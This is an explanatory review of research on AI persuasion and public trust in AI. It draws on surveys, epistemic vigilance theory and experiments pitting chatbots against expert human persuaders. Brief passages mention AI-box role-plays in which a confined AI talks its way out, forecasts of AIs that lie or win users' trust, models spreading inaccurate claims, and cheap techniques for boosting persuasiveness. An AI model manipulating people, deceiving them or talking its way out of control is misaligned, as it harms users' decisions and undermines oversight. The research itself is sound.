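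Copies of one model are very close to being followers, because they run on the same trained parameters, the numbers that determine how the model responds. If training left the model wrong about savings bonds, or aiming to sell them, every copy has the same fault. Chatbots usually choose their words partly at random, so asking again can expose a chance mistake, and agreement between copies is slight evidence that an answer isn't one. But asking again can't expose an error or an aim that all the copies share. A popular model could also give the same answer to millions of people, who might then take one another's agreement as confirmation.

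A model from another company is a better second source, but it isn't fully independent if both companies trained their models on much of the same text. Goldman warns that two people in the same intellectual field are often influenced by the same third party, even when neither influences the other. The bank is a better source still, because its answer comes from the terms of the bond, not from a model.

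### The case that people are hard to fool

Sperber and colleagues argue that people have defences against being misled. Listeners gain a great deal from what others tell them, but speakers can gain by saying whatever has the desired effect, true or not. If listeners could not protect themselves, communication would stop benefiting them. People still rely on it heavily, which suggests that they calibrate their trust well enough to benefit on average.

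Sperber and colleagues describe epistemic vigilance as the opposite of blind trust, but compatible with trust itself. They compare it to walking down a crowded street. People walk close to strangers without hesitation because everyone pays some attention to where the others are going, and more when someone behaves oddly.

Some of this vigilance concerns the speaker, who must be both competent and benevolent to be reliable. Children as young as three prefer informants with both qualities, and four-year-olds can predict that a dishonest informant will give false information. The rest concerns what the speaker says. Suppose you believe Gil is a doctor, and a friend tells you he is 22. Medical training takes many years, so you have to doubt either your friend or your belief about Gil. Sperber and colleagues think people notice such conflicts almost automatically, because understanding a sentence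 already brings related beliefs to mind.

Daniel Gilbert and his colleagues found evidence that people believe first and check later. They showed participants statements about the meanings of Hopi words, such as "A Monishna is a star", and then told them whether each one was true or false. Participants who were distracted while being told tended to remember false statements as true. But the participants had no reason to care whether a Monishna was a star. A later experiment by Hasson, Simmons and Todorov used statements that would matter more if they were false, such as "Patrick is a good father", and the automatic acceptance disappeared. This is encouraging for the woman with £5,000, who has a strong reason to care whether the chatbot is right.

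In *How Gullible Are We?*, Mercier (2017) draws a similar conclusion from a wider review of psychology and social science. Mercier, who co-authored the 2010 paper, has since extended the argument to politics and advertising. According to *Why people are not as gullible as we think*, a page about his book *Not Born Yesterday*, virtually all attempts at mass persuasion fail. UnHerd reports that he found Nazi propaganda did not fool most people, and that even vocal flat-earthers keep that belief separate from the rest of their lives. In a *Book Review* on the website Traditions of Conflict, the reviewer accepts that scholars have exaggerated gullibility but is much less convinced that vigilance makes successful deception rare, since a fraudster can do well even if most people see through him.

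The evolutionary argument in *Risks from AI persuasion*, that an untrusted stranger should have few quick ways to manipulate people, supports the same conclusion. Barnes cites the CIA's MKUltra programme, which looked for extreme methods of controlling people and had little success, though her impression is that the agency did not run it especially well. She also notes that only about 5% of Americans switched their leaning between the two main parties from 2011 to 2017, which would be surprising if a short exposure to the right message could convert people.

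### What vigilance needs from a speaker

Human vigilance developed among human speakers, and some of the cues it relies on may mean little when they come from a machine. A person who can immediately give nine detailed reasons for buying a bond has usually studied the subject, but a listener can't safely assume the same of a language model.

Sperber and colleagues explain that people who keep dealing with one another have a reason to be honest, because a lie that helps them now can hurt them later. A chatbot's developer also has a reputation to protect, and a scandal could be expensive. But if the chatbot misleads one customer in a private conversation, she may never find out, in which case she can't warn anyone else.

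Someone reading a chatbot's text has no face or voice to judge, but this may matter less than one would expect, because those cues were never very reliable. Sperber and colleagues report that people judge a stranger's trustworthiness from a photograph in a tenth of a second, and that these judgements correlate at 0.73 with those made without a time limit. These findings don't show that the judgements are accurate. Research on lying finds that even trained people struggle to detect it from a speaker's behaviour.

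People can check the content of a claim whether or not the speaker is human, and this is the best reason to expect vigilance to work on machines. However, a skilled speaker can exploit a weakness in this check. Sperber and colleagues think that people compare a new claim with only a small set of related beliefs, because searching everything they know would take too long. A speaker who meets resistance can bring up other facts that favour the claim. Honest argument works this way too, and reminding people of relevant facts often helps them reach the truth. But a chatbot that kept the woman thinking about interest rates, and never about her roof, could make the bond fit everything she had in mind.

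Much of Mercier's evidence also concerns mass persuasion, such as speeches, propaganda and advertisements. Unlike a chatbot, these cannot answer an individual's objections, so the failure of propaganda is only partial evidence that a long, responsive conversation would fail. The risk exists even if people's vigilance still works, because people are supposed to change their minds when they hear good arguments. A system that could produce convincing imitations of good arguments would be exploiting a tendency that normally serves people well.

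### Forecasts of superhuman persuasion

In 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, predicted that AI systems would become better persuaders than any human well before they achieved general intelligence (Krywko, 2025, *Researchers find what makes AI chatbots politically persuasive*). His forecast carries some weight because he sees unreleased systems, but it is not evidence that the ability exists.

In *Risks from AI persuasion*, Barnes imagines telling people that they are about to talk to an AI that may lie to them and can generate fake videos, then letting them talk to it for as long as they like. She would call its persuasion "highly competent" if about half of them came away trusting it above their other sources of information for at least the next few days. She gave estimates that she called "very made-up". She put the chance of this becoming possible at least a year before AI could do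 long-term strategic planning at 15%, assuming about $100 million of dedicated effort. Her figure for a helpful assistant that gradually wins its user's trust was 30%.

*Political persuasion by artificial intelligence* (2025), a commentary in *Science* on two sets of experiments, judged that AI could be effectively but "not extraordinarily" persuasive. In *Language models are persuasive*, the psychologist Tom Stafford says he thinks the models in such experiments persuade as people do, by citing evidence and making arguments, but can do so on a new scale. Newer models have since surpassed the ones these judgements were based on, so the judgements are stronger evidence that superhuman persuasion had not yet arrived than that forecasts of it are wrong. In informal role-plays known as AI-box experiments, a person playing a confined AI has sometimes talked another person into releasing it, but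 the players have generally kept the transcripts private, so the results are weak evidence.

A listener can reasonably distrust the system even if these forecasts don't come true. In the Bayesian calculation, being convinced is evidence for a claim only if the system is more convincing when it is right than when it is wrong. A clumsy speaker who won over one listener in ten, whether or not the claim was true, would also give that listener no evidence. Superhuman ability would put more people in this position, on more subjects, and would make it more dangerous for them to rely on feeling convinced.

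### The cost of refusing good arguments

One response is to stop letting clever arguments change one's mind. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander defends a version of this in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2013). Psychologists use "learned helplessness" to describe an animal or person that has stopped trying to escape something unpleasant because earlier attempts failed. Alexander starts with a friend in business who complained that he could not find recruits with the basic skill of believing arguments, meaning accepting the conclusion of a valid argument even if it was unpopular or inconvenient.

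Alexander thought that lacking this skill could be a sensible defence. He had read unorthodox books about ancient history and found them convincing, then found the rebuttals just as convincing. He concluded that, on this subject, his being convinced by an argument was very weak evidence that it was true. He was about as likely to be convinced by a false argument as by a true one (in Bayesian terms, a likelihood ratio close to 1), so he was right to keep his earlier view, which was roughly that of most historians.

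The policy suits subjects such as ancient history, where wrong positions can come with convincing arguments and an outsider has no quick way to test them. It suits the savings bond much less, because the bank's published terms can settle the question. It also makes people miss many truths when most speakers are honest. Suppose 200 people each ask a different system about a claim, with s = 0.9, and the claim is true for half of them. All 100 people for whom it is true will hear a convincing argument, and so will about 10 of the others. If everyone refused to be convinced, about 10 people would avoid an error, but 100 would miss a truth.

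Whether that is too high a price depends on the stakes. Acting on a claim pays on average only if the chance that it is true exceeds

loss if false / (loss if false + gain if true).

Suppose the woman would gain £50 from the bond if she could withdraw early and lose £450 if she could not. The threshold is 450 / 500 = 90%. If she started at 50%, a system with s = 0.9 would raise her confidence to 91%, just above the threshold, while one with s = 0.5 would raise it only to 67%. For a recipe or a film recommendation, where a bad choice does about as much harm as a good one does good, even the second system's advice would be worth following.

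Refusing to be persuaded also leaves people with whatever they already believed, which they may have got from someone less honest than the chatbot. If a fraudster had already talked the woman into moving her £5,000, he would benefit from her habit of ignoring good arguments, because she would ignore the chatbot's correct warning against it.

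## How much people trust an AI system before they know it

People who have never used a chatbot already have some idea of how much to trust one, from the news, from friends or from other machines. In the Bayesian calculation, this idea was s, the chance that the system argues only for what is true. No survey measures s directly, but surveys show whether people tend to start out wary or trusting.

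### What the large surveys found

*Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, conducted for the University of Melbourne and the accountancy firm KPMG between November 2024 and January 2025. It defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to an AI system, for example by relying on its output or giving it personal data. Each person answered questions about generative AI, AI in healthcare, AI in hiring or AI in general. Overall, 46% were at least somewhat willing to trust it, 35% were unwilling and the rest were neither.

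Many people use AI without trusting it. Two-thirds of the sample used it regularly, which could mean only once every few months, and 38% used it at least weekly. About 65% thought that AI systems give accurate and reliable output, but only 52% thought they were safe, secure and ethically sound. In Sperber and colleagues' terms, the public seems more willing to assume that an AI system is competent than that it is benevolent.

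A newer survey by Gallup and Microsoft covers 37 countries so far, with about 1,000 adults in each. Diego-Rosell (2026) reports in *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* that optimism outweighs concern across these countries but trust varies widely. In the median country, 36% of people trust the accuracy of AI's answers a lot or completely, according to Punto Informatico's *Gli americani hanno paura dell'AI, ma la usano*, and a majority do so only in Israel, Vietnam, China and Nigeria. In 35 of the 37 countries, more people expect AI to help their country than trust its answers.

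The two surveys reached different populations. Cave's *Many countries are optimistic about AI, poll finds* reports that 57% of people in Gallup's median country had never tried AI, whereas only 20% of Gillespie and colleagues' sample never used it. The choice of countries explains some of the gap, but Gillespie and colleagues also surveyed people online. Half of their respondents had been to university, and 92% of their Nigerian respondents used AI at least every few months. Such a sample leaves out many people who have yet to use AI. In Malawi, Gallup found that only 12% of people had heard of AI and 3% had used it, according to Crónica's *Estudio global revela optimismo hacia la IA* (2026). Pew Research Center's *Concerns about AI are especially widespread in high-income countries* (2026) reports that a median of 28% of people in middle-income countries had heard nothing about AI, compared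 with 9% in high-income countries.

Americans are quickly adopting chatbots without thinking well of them. In NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026), the share who never used AI in everyday life fell from 51% in April 2025 to 38% that November. About half of American adults now use chatbots, but more adults expect AI to affect them badly than well, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026). Gallup's survey with Bentley University (2026) found that few Americans trust businesses to use AI responsibly.

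These figures are easy to misread because "trust in AI" can mean several things.

| Survey | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gillespie and colleagues, 47 countries | Willingness to trust generative AI | 44% at least somewhat willing |
| Gallup and Microsoft, 37 countries | Accuracy of AI's answers | 36% trust it much or completely (median country) |
| Bentley and Gallup, United States | Businesses using AI responsibly | 27% trust them "a lot" or "some" |

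The polling company Morning Consult instead asks whether people trust a particular AI brand to do the right thing. Laughlin (2026) sets out the method in *AI Trust Report 2026*. The woman with £5,000 could trust a chatbot's arithmetic, distrust the bank that runs it and have no opinion about the brand. Only her views of the arithmetic and the bank bear directly on whether she should believe the chatbot's advice.

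### Why people who know less may be keener to use AI

Seven studies in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025) found that people with lower AI literacy tend to be more receptive to AI. AI literacy means what a person actually knows about AI, usually measured by a multiple-choice test, and receptivity means their inclination to use it. Most people expect the opposite. Tully, Longoni and Appel polled four groups, and between 64% and 74% of each predicted that people who understand AI would be the keenest on it. All 36 executives at a European insurer said they would aim new AI products at the more knowledgeable customers.

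In one study, 234 undergraduates took a 25-question test and looked at a sample of ChatGPT's writing. They then rated how much of four written assignments they would hand over to it, from 1 (none) to 5 (submit its work unchanged). Ratings were about half a point lower for every ten more questions a student answered correctly. Conscientious students may simply know more and cheat less, but in a study of 401 online workers, those who scored lower on a different test had also used AI tools more often in the previous six months. That link barely changed after allowing for general knowledge, readiness to adopt technology and desire for autonomy.

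Tully and colleagues suggest that people who know less about AI are keener to use it because it seems magical to them. A program can predict whether a joke is funny by matching patterns, without having a sense of humour. Someone who doesn't know this may feel awe, which makes them want to use the program. In a study of 1,000 people, those who scored lower on knowledge of AI found it more magical and awe-inspiring. They also thought it less capable and feared it more, so their enthusiasm did not come from confidence in its abilities.

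If this explanation is right, the pattern should disappear for tasks that don't seem to need human qualities. Tully and colleagues tested this by randomly assigning 1,006 people to consider one kind of task or the other. Compared with people with higher scores, those with lower scores leaned more towards AI over a human for tasks that seemed to call for distinctively human qualities, such as emotion or humour, and less towards it for the other tasks. A newcomer might therefore be more drawn to a chatbot's sympathy about her roof than to its calculation of the interest.

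The evidence that people who know less about AI are more receptive to it is stronger than the evidence for why. Tully and colleagues used three measures of AI literacy and preregistered six of their seven studies, but all seven come from one team. They could not randomly assign people to know more or less about AI, so some other difference between the groups could explain both the awe and the enthusiasm. Their comparison of 27 countries is weaker still, because its index of AI talent, built from job titles, coursework and programming activity, probably reflects a country's specialists more than its public. Countries with twice the score were on average about 6 points less receptive on a 100-point scale, or a little under 4 points after adjusting for income, education and life expectancy.

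Gillespie and colleagues found what looks like the opposite, with people trained in AI reporting more trust in it. However, they measured trust rather than eagerness to use AI, and they asked people to rate their own knowledge. Someone who chats with an AI system every day could feel well informed and still fail a test on how it works. In their sample, 61% had no training in AI, yet 55% said they could judge whether an AI system's answers were accurate.

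Tully and colleagues suggest that companies may benefit from marketing AI to people with lower AI literacy, and warn that demystifying AI may reduce its appeal. A company that followed this advice would target the customers least able to understand what its product was doing.

### What people assumed about earlier machines

Psychologists studied first impressions of automated advice long before chatbots. In *The Role of Trust in Automation Reliance*, Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003) showed students slides of countryside and asked whether each one contained a camouflaged soldier. An automated aid also gave a verdict. The students initially assumed that the aid was reliable, but after seeing it make mistakes they distrusted it, even when it was reliable. Explaining why the aid might err made students trust and rely on it more, including when that trust was unwarranted.

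In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey studied how people react to an algorithm's mistakes. Participants chose whether to stake a bonus on a statistical model's forecasts or a person's, for instance of how well business students would do. Those who had first watched the model make forecasts, including mistaken ones, were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it beat the human forecaster.

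*Algorithm Appreciation*, by Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), seems to contradict this. They asked people to make an estimate, such as a stranger's weight from a photograph, then gave them advice and let them revise it. The weight a person gives to advice is

(final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

People gave the same advice more weight when they believed it came from an algorithm than when they believed it came from other people. Weight is the fraction of the distance from a person's first guess to the advice that they move, so someone who guesses 60 kg, hears 80 kg and settles on 68 kg has given the advice a weight of 8 / 20 = 0.4. The preference for algorithms weakened when people chose between the algorithm's estimate and their own, and professionals who made forecasts regularly relied on the algorithm's advice less than lay people did.

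The findings are consistent if people presume that a machine is competent until they see it fail. Logg and colleagues' participants had not seen the algorithm make a mistake, whereas Dietvorst and colleagues' had. Some of the apparent conflict also comes from different uses of "algorithm aversion". In slides on their research, Tully and colleagues use the term for a general preference for human decisions, which is broader than a reaction to seeing errors.

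All three sets of experiments used narrow tools whose mistakes were easy to see, but a chatbot's mistakes often aren't. If it wrongly tells the woman that she can withdraw her money early, she may not find out until the roof leaks. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) found in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* that people overestimated how often a model's answers were right when they read its usual explanations. Longer explanations made them more confident, even when the answers were no more accurate. People could go on trusting a more capable model for longer if it made fewer obvious mistakes. If someone did notice a mistake, the model could give a plausible reason for it, which is what restored the students' trust in the soldier-spotting aid.

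### Whether trust grows with use

People who use AI more tend to trust it more. In the Gallup and Microsoft survey, 45% of Americans who use AI daily trust its accuracy, compared with 8% of those who have never used it. According to Punto Informatico, Gallup says it cannot tell whether using AI creates trust or people who already trust AI use it more.

Selection alone could produce the whole gap, even if using AI changed nobody's mind. Suppose 27 of 100 people trust AI before any of them has tried it. Then 18 of these 27 become daily users and 2 never try it, while 22 of the other 73 become daily users and 23 never try it. As a result, 45% of daily users (18 of 40) trust AI, compared with 8% of people who never try it (2 of 25).

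Trends over time also suggest that using AI doesn't simply build trust. In the 17 countries that Gillespie and colleagues surveyed in both 2022 and 2024, the share of people willing to rely on AI systems fell from 52% to 43%, while the share who felt worried rose from 49% to 62%. ChatGPT made AI a household product during this period. Gillespie and colleagues think people probably became more aware of AI's limits as they used it, but alarming news could have had the same effect on people who had never used it.

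Worry does not change steadily with use either. Cave reports that 74% of Americans who have never used AI are worried about it, as are 80% of occasional users and 68% of daily users. A little experience may unsettle people and more may reassure them, or worried people may try AI and then seldom use it. Crónica reports that even among daily users, half or fewer trust the information AI gives them in Ireland, the Netherlands, Canada, Britain and the United States.

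None of these surveys followed the same people over time. Gillespie and colleagues drew a new sample each time, so their figures describe how countries changed but cannot show how one person's trust changes between a first conversation and a fifth. To measure that, researchers would have to question people before they had ever used a chatbot and again after each of their early sessions. The experiments with older machines come closer because they recorded people's reactions before and after an error, but they lasted only one sitting and the aid could not hold a conversation.

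### Whether distrust protects people

Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, cite two earlier sets of experiments in which people who distrusted AI were less persuaded by talking to it. Costello and colleagues studied conversations about conspiracy theories, and Lin and colleagues studied conversations about election candidates. This suggests that surveys of trust can help in judging risk.

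The Bayesian calculation predicts the same thing, but those people weren't randomly assigned to distrust AI, so they may also have been more sceptical of every source or surer of their opinions on the subject. Orchinik and Rand's own trial randomly assigned people to see a warning or not. The warning roughly halved how much their attitudes changed, without significantly lowering their general trust in AI. Knowing that a system might be trying to persuade them seems to have made people harder to persuade, independently of how much they trusted AI in general.

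Resisting persuasion by an AI was not always good for people. Costello and colleagues used AI to talk participants out of false beliefs, so those who resisted were more likely to stay wrong. Low trust in a survey therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the public is well protected.

### What people say and what they do

Stated trust is a poor guide to what someone will do in a conversation. Gillespie and colleagues found a correlation of 0.48 between trusting AI and using it, so many people could be using AI they don't trust. At work, two in three employees said they had relied on AI's output without evaluating it, and more than half said they had made mistakes because of AI. These figures are self-reported, and some people may understate how often this happens out of embarrassment. But they suggest that someone can tell a pollster she is wary of AI and then accept its answer because she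 is in a hurry.

A person might say she trusts AI but still check every answer that affects her savings. General questions about trust don't show which topics people check, how much they would risk on an answer, or whether they would notice a misleading omission.

This makes it hard to say whether newcomers are more at risk. They might be less so, since Americans who have never used AI say they trust its accuracy far less than daily users do. Tully and colleagues found that people who know less about AI tend to be more receptive to it, but knowing little about AI is different from being new to it. The online workers who knew least about AI had used it most, so many of the people most receptive to AI may already be regular users.

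There are still good reasons to worry about newcomers. They have had fewer chances to catch a chatbot in a mistake, and those who assume machines are competent have had no reason to stop. Their low stated trust may come from headlines about AI in general and disappear when a polite, fluent system answers their question. This is plausible, but measures of stated trust and willingness to use AI cannot establish it. A direct test would have the same system try to persuade people who have never used a chatbot and people who use one daily, with a control group for each, and compare the effects.

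## Laboratory experiments on how far one conversation changes minds

Laboratory experiments measure how much a capable model can change a stranger's opinion in about 15 minutes, whereas surveys record what people say they would trust. Most experiments recruit whoever signs up, so they don't separate newcomers from regular users.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) made the most demanding comparison of AI with human persuaders in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. In four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, AI systems and people tried to persuade 6,923 participants over 18,978 conversations.

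### A contest with human persuaders

In the first three experiments, paid volunteers rated their agreement with one of ten British policy proposals on a scale from 0 to 100. Software then connected each volunteer at random to a human or an AI persuader, who argued for the proposal in typed messages. Nobody told the volunteers which they had. A typical conversation lasted six exchanges and 14 minutes. Afterwards, the volunteers rated the proposal again. The control group instead chatted with ChatGPT-4o about a non-political topic.

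The AI persuaders were Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6, ChatGPT-4o, GPT-5.4, Grok 4.20 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all instructed to argue by giving information. The human persuaders came from four groups.

| Persuaders | Number | Pay and preparation | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 132 | £12 an hour, £10 bonus for the best tenth | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | £24 an hour plus bonuses; about 13 practice conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 |
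| Elite debaters | 56 | £30 an hour plus bonuses; about 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | £140 an hour plus prizes; a week's notice of the topics | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The tournament winners were roughly the top tenth of 1,154 online workers who had competed over four rounds. Every debater had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters chose the ten proposals by voting for those they expected to argue best. The canvassers worked for a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 canvassing conversations in their careers. The best persuader in each of these three groups could win £1,000.

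Hackenburg and colleagues estimated a separate effect for every human persuader in the first two experiments, since an average can hide a few exceptionally persuasive people. The highest estimate was 9.9 points, compared with 13.9 for the AI. The AI was also more persuasive than the humans on all ten proposals, by 3.0 to 9.6 points. Its lead was somewhat larger among people who knew little about the issue (7.0 points) than among those who knew more (5.4).

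Of the people who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the various human groups.

### What happened when the AI had to slow down

Forty-three of the debaters returned for another attempt after two four-hour coaching sessions. They could chat with the AI that had beaten them and read its instructions. They could also see how far each of their conversations had moved the other person, and what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they wrote 19% more words per message and made 54% more checkable claims. Their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 point, which could easily be chance. The AI's lead, measured separately in each experiment, shrank from 6.0 points before coaching to 4.1 after.

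The researchers then handicapped the AI. In the first experiment, a debater took about 95 seconds to write a reply of 54 words, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. The handicapped version had to wait about 92 seconds before each reply and aim for an average of 51 words. Because the models followed the word limit only loosely, the researchers reset it each day to

(E − pM) / (1 − p),

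where E is the debaters' average, M is the model's average so far and p is the share of the data already collected. For example, a model that had averaged 57 words halfway through would get a new limit of (51 − 0.5 × 57) / 0.5 = 45.

When the AI was limited to human speed and length, its estimated lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). Without those limits, the same models did 4.2 points better. People stayed for about as many exchanges either way, but the limited AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37.

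The handicap also lowered people's ratings of the AI's arguments and of how much they had learned, each by nearly 12 points. Ratings of enjoyment and of feeling understood fell by about half as much, but people found the slower AI more human.

### Why claim density may not be the cause

These results suggest that the AI was more persuasive than people because it made more claims in the time available. Across 13 sets of conversations, some with people and some with AI, claim density accounted for 89% of the variation in average persuasive effect. Once Hackenburg and colleagues adjusted for claim density, the remaining difference between people and AI was small enough to be due to chance.

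Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in an earlier and larger project, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. They had 19 models discuss 707 political issues with 76,977 British adults, and randomly instructed the models to use one of eight strategies. Telling a model to supply facts and evidence produced an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for telling it only to be as persuasive as it could. Two strategies from political psychology did worse than that basic instruction: moral reframing, which recasts an issue in terms of the listener's values, and deep canvassing, which relies on sympathetic listening and personal stories. Across the strategies, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

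A close correlation does not prove that the claims themselves changed people's minds. The handicap altered the length of the replies, their speed and the number of claims together. Someone who waits a minute and a half for a short message may lose interest or think of an objection. An experiment that varied only the number of claims would isolate their effect. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found that the number of claims was more closely tied to persuasion than the number of words, but people who make many claims may also argue more clearly or know the subject better.

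Within a single conversation, a listener who is starting to agree may ask more questions and so receive more claims, which means that persuasion can increase the number of claims. Randomly assigning the strategies avoids this problem because the model receives its instruction before the conversation starts. Still, telling a model to use facts probably changes its tone and structure too, and the correlation across strategies was imprecise, at 0.76 with an interval from 0.05 to 0.99.

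A rough calculation gives another reason for caution. At 0.3 points per claim, losing 25 claims should have lowered the handicapped AI's result by 7.5 points, but it fell by only 4.2. Either later claims add less than earlier ones, or the figure of 0.3 includes the influence of something else.

If claims do matter, each might add a little weight, or a long list might be more likely to include the one point that answers a particular listener's worry. The number of claims might also act as a cue, as it did for Petty and Cacioppo's students when the compulsory exam was ten years away. A woman who hears 37 claims about a savings bond would be responding to their content in the first two cases and using their number as a shortcut in the third.

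### Inaccurate claims that went unnoticed

Stafford regards the importance of evidence and argument in such experiments as good news for human rationality, but it is good news only if people can tell good evidence from bad. In the contest with human persuaders, they mostly could not. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims were as strongly associated as accurate ones with participants feeling they had learned a lot, and about as strongly associated with persuasion. This is the case in the Bayesian calculation where being convinced is no evidence that a claim is true.

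An automated fact-checker, whose ratings agreed closely with those of professionals on a sample, rated 81% of the models' claims in the 2025 project as more accurate than not. The most persuasive instruction, which told models to use information, also made the most persuasive models less accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was given this instruction, 62% of its claims were rated more accurate than not, compared with 78% under other instructions. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move opinion by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.5 points among people who disagreed at the start, and that nearly 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

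The models seem to make false claims because they make so many claims, and the falsehoods don't seem to be what persuades people. When the researchers told one model, Llama 3.1 405B, to use invented information, it became no more persuasive, but this was a weak test because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. People make inaccurate claims too, and in the later contest some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, while others were far less accurate. The participants were judging ordinary policies, so these experiments don't show how well a model can argue for an outright falsehood.

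### Why other experiments found smaller effects

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues published the best-known election experiments in *Nature* in 2025, in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*. According to Scimex's *Can AI chatbots be used to influence voters?*, they randomly assigned 2,306 Americans to a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary in the same journal by Vargiu and Nai (2025), puts the effect of three rounds of messages at about 2 to 3 points. David Rand, one of the senior researchers, told Scientific American that this was "not a huge effect", although it was larger than he would expect from campaign advertisements.

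The effects were larger elsewhere. The Star's *Studies* (2025), a news report, describes shifts of up to 10 points among opposition supporters in Canada and Poland, where roughly one person in ten named a different choice when asked how they would vote that day. Vargiu and Nai write that effects also reached double figures on a Massachusetts proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs. Voters had heard about Trump and Harris for years, but many had probably given the drugs proposal little thought. If that explains the difference, effects may also be larger for something a person has only just come across, such as a savings bond.

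In the election experiments, chatbots persuaded people more by discussing a candidate's policies than the candidate's personality. As in the British research, supplying factual claims was among the strongest predictors of persuasion. Some of these claims were false, even though the models had instructions to stay factual, and models arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims.

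Models also differ in how persuasive they are, and the training developers do after a model has learned from its initial mass of text seems to have made more difference than scale. Among models that Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had trained identically for conversation, larger ones were more persuasive. Across all the models, a tenfold increase in the computing power used in training was associated with a gain of about 1.6 points. But two versions of GPT-4o that were probably the same size differed by 3.5 points, and the newer one was more persuasive than both GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, which were thought to be much larger.

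People outside the large AI companies can close some of this gap cheaply. The researchers trained a second model to predict how far a reply would change someone's mind, then used it to pick the best of at least 12 candidate replies at each turn. This raised the effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small, freely available model, from about 6 points to about 9, roughly the same as the older GPT-4o. With commercial models, the gain averaged only 0.6 points.

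Until recently, most comparisons found AI and people about equally persuasive. *Is artificial intelligence more persuasive than humans?* (Huang and Wang) combined 121 experiments on many kinds of AI agents, including virtual assistants and robot journalists, and found them as persuasive as people overall. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies of language models, with 17,422 participants. The average difference in persuasiveness between the models and people was 0.02 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.09.

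A difference of zero here means that AI persuaded as well as people did. If individual opinions have a standard deviation of 25 points, as in the savings bond example, the AI's 8.2-point lead over random online workers would be 0.33 standard deviations, far outside that interval. Hölbling and colleagues stopped searching for studies in May 2025, before any of the contests with debaters. The studies they included used models from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7, and seven of the twelve comparisons involved a single written message instead of a conversation.

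The format probably explains part of the gap. In the 2025 British project, a conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model, and with GPT-4.5 the advantage was 52%. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) had found no clear benefit from interaction, so the point is open to dispute, but the British project had a much larger sample than earlier studies. When Hölbling and colleagues analysed model, format and subject together, conversations were also more persuasive than single messages, though they warn that twelve estimates are too few to support so many explanations.

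Even single messages written by AI have sometimes been more persuasive than those written by professionals. In *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts*, Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) showed 4,955 Americans messages by GPT-4 or by political consultants on vaccine mandates, election rigging and deportation. GPT-4's messages were about 2 to 3 points more persuasive overall, but nearly all of this advantage came from arguments associated with the political right. Speed of reply can't explain the advantage, because participants read finished texts.

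### Whether knowing the listener helps

In a first conversation, a system may know only what the person types, but the experiments suggest that this makes it only slightly less persuasive. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tried three ways of personalising a conversation. They gave the model the person's initial rating and reasons, trained models on conversations labelled with personal details, and used those details to choose among candidate replies. Personalisation added 0.43 points on average, with an interval from 0.22 to 0.64, and no method added more than one point in any experiment.

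Earlier experiments with single messages also found no clear benefit from tailoring them to the reader. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) had GPT-4 write messages using readers' personal data, and found them not significantly more persuasive than messages written without it. Argyle and colleagues also found that customised messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. In an experiment by Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues, having GPT-4 write in the style of the reader's own party did not significantly increase persuasion overall, perhaps because readers could identify the intended party only 46% of the time.

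The main evidence on the other side comes from *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4*, by Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025). Participants debated either another person or GPT-4, which sometimes had personal details about its opponent. GPT-4 was clearly more persuasive than people only when it had those details. But that does not establish that the details made the difference, since GPT-4 with them might not have been clearly better than GPT-4 without them. Hölbling and colleagues list 300 participants for each of the study's two comparisons with people, which is far too few to measure an effect as small as 0.43 points. With a standard deviation of 25 points, and no adjustment for people's initial views, an 80% chance of detecting it would require

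2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (25 / 0.43)² ≈ 53,000

people in each group.

Adapting to the listener may still help a chatbot persuade. Any chatbot can respond to what the person has just written, so the experiments measure only the value of additional information or training. They also concern political opinions. Jiang and colleagues' models exploited more specific information, such as a customer's admission that money was tight, which is much more useful for selling her a bond than her age or party.

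### How much was left months later

In September 2026, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues invited their participants back, and 2,782 people from the first three experiments rated the same policies again, five to ten months after the conversation. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero.

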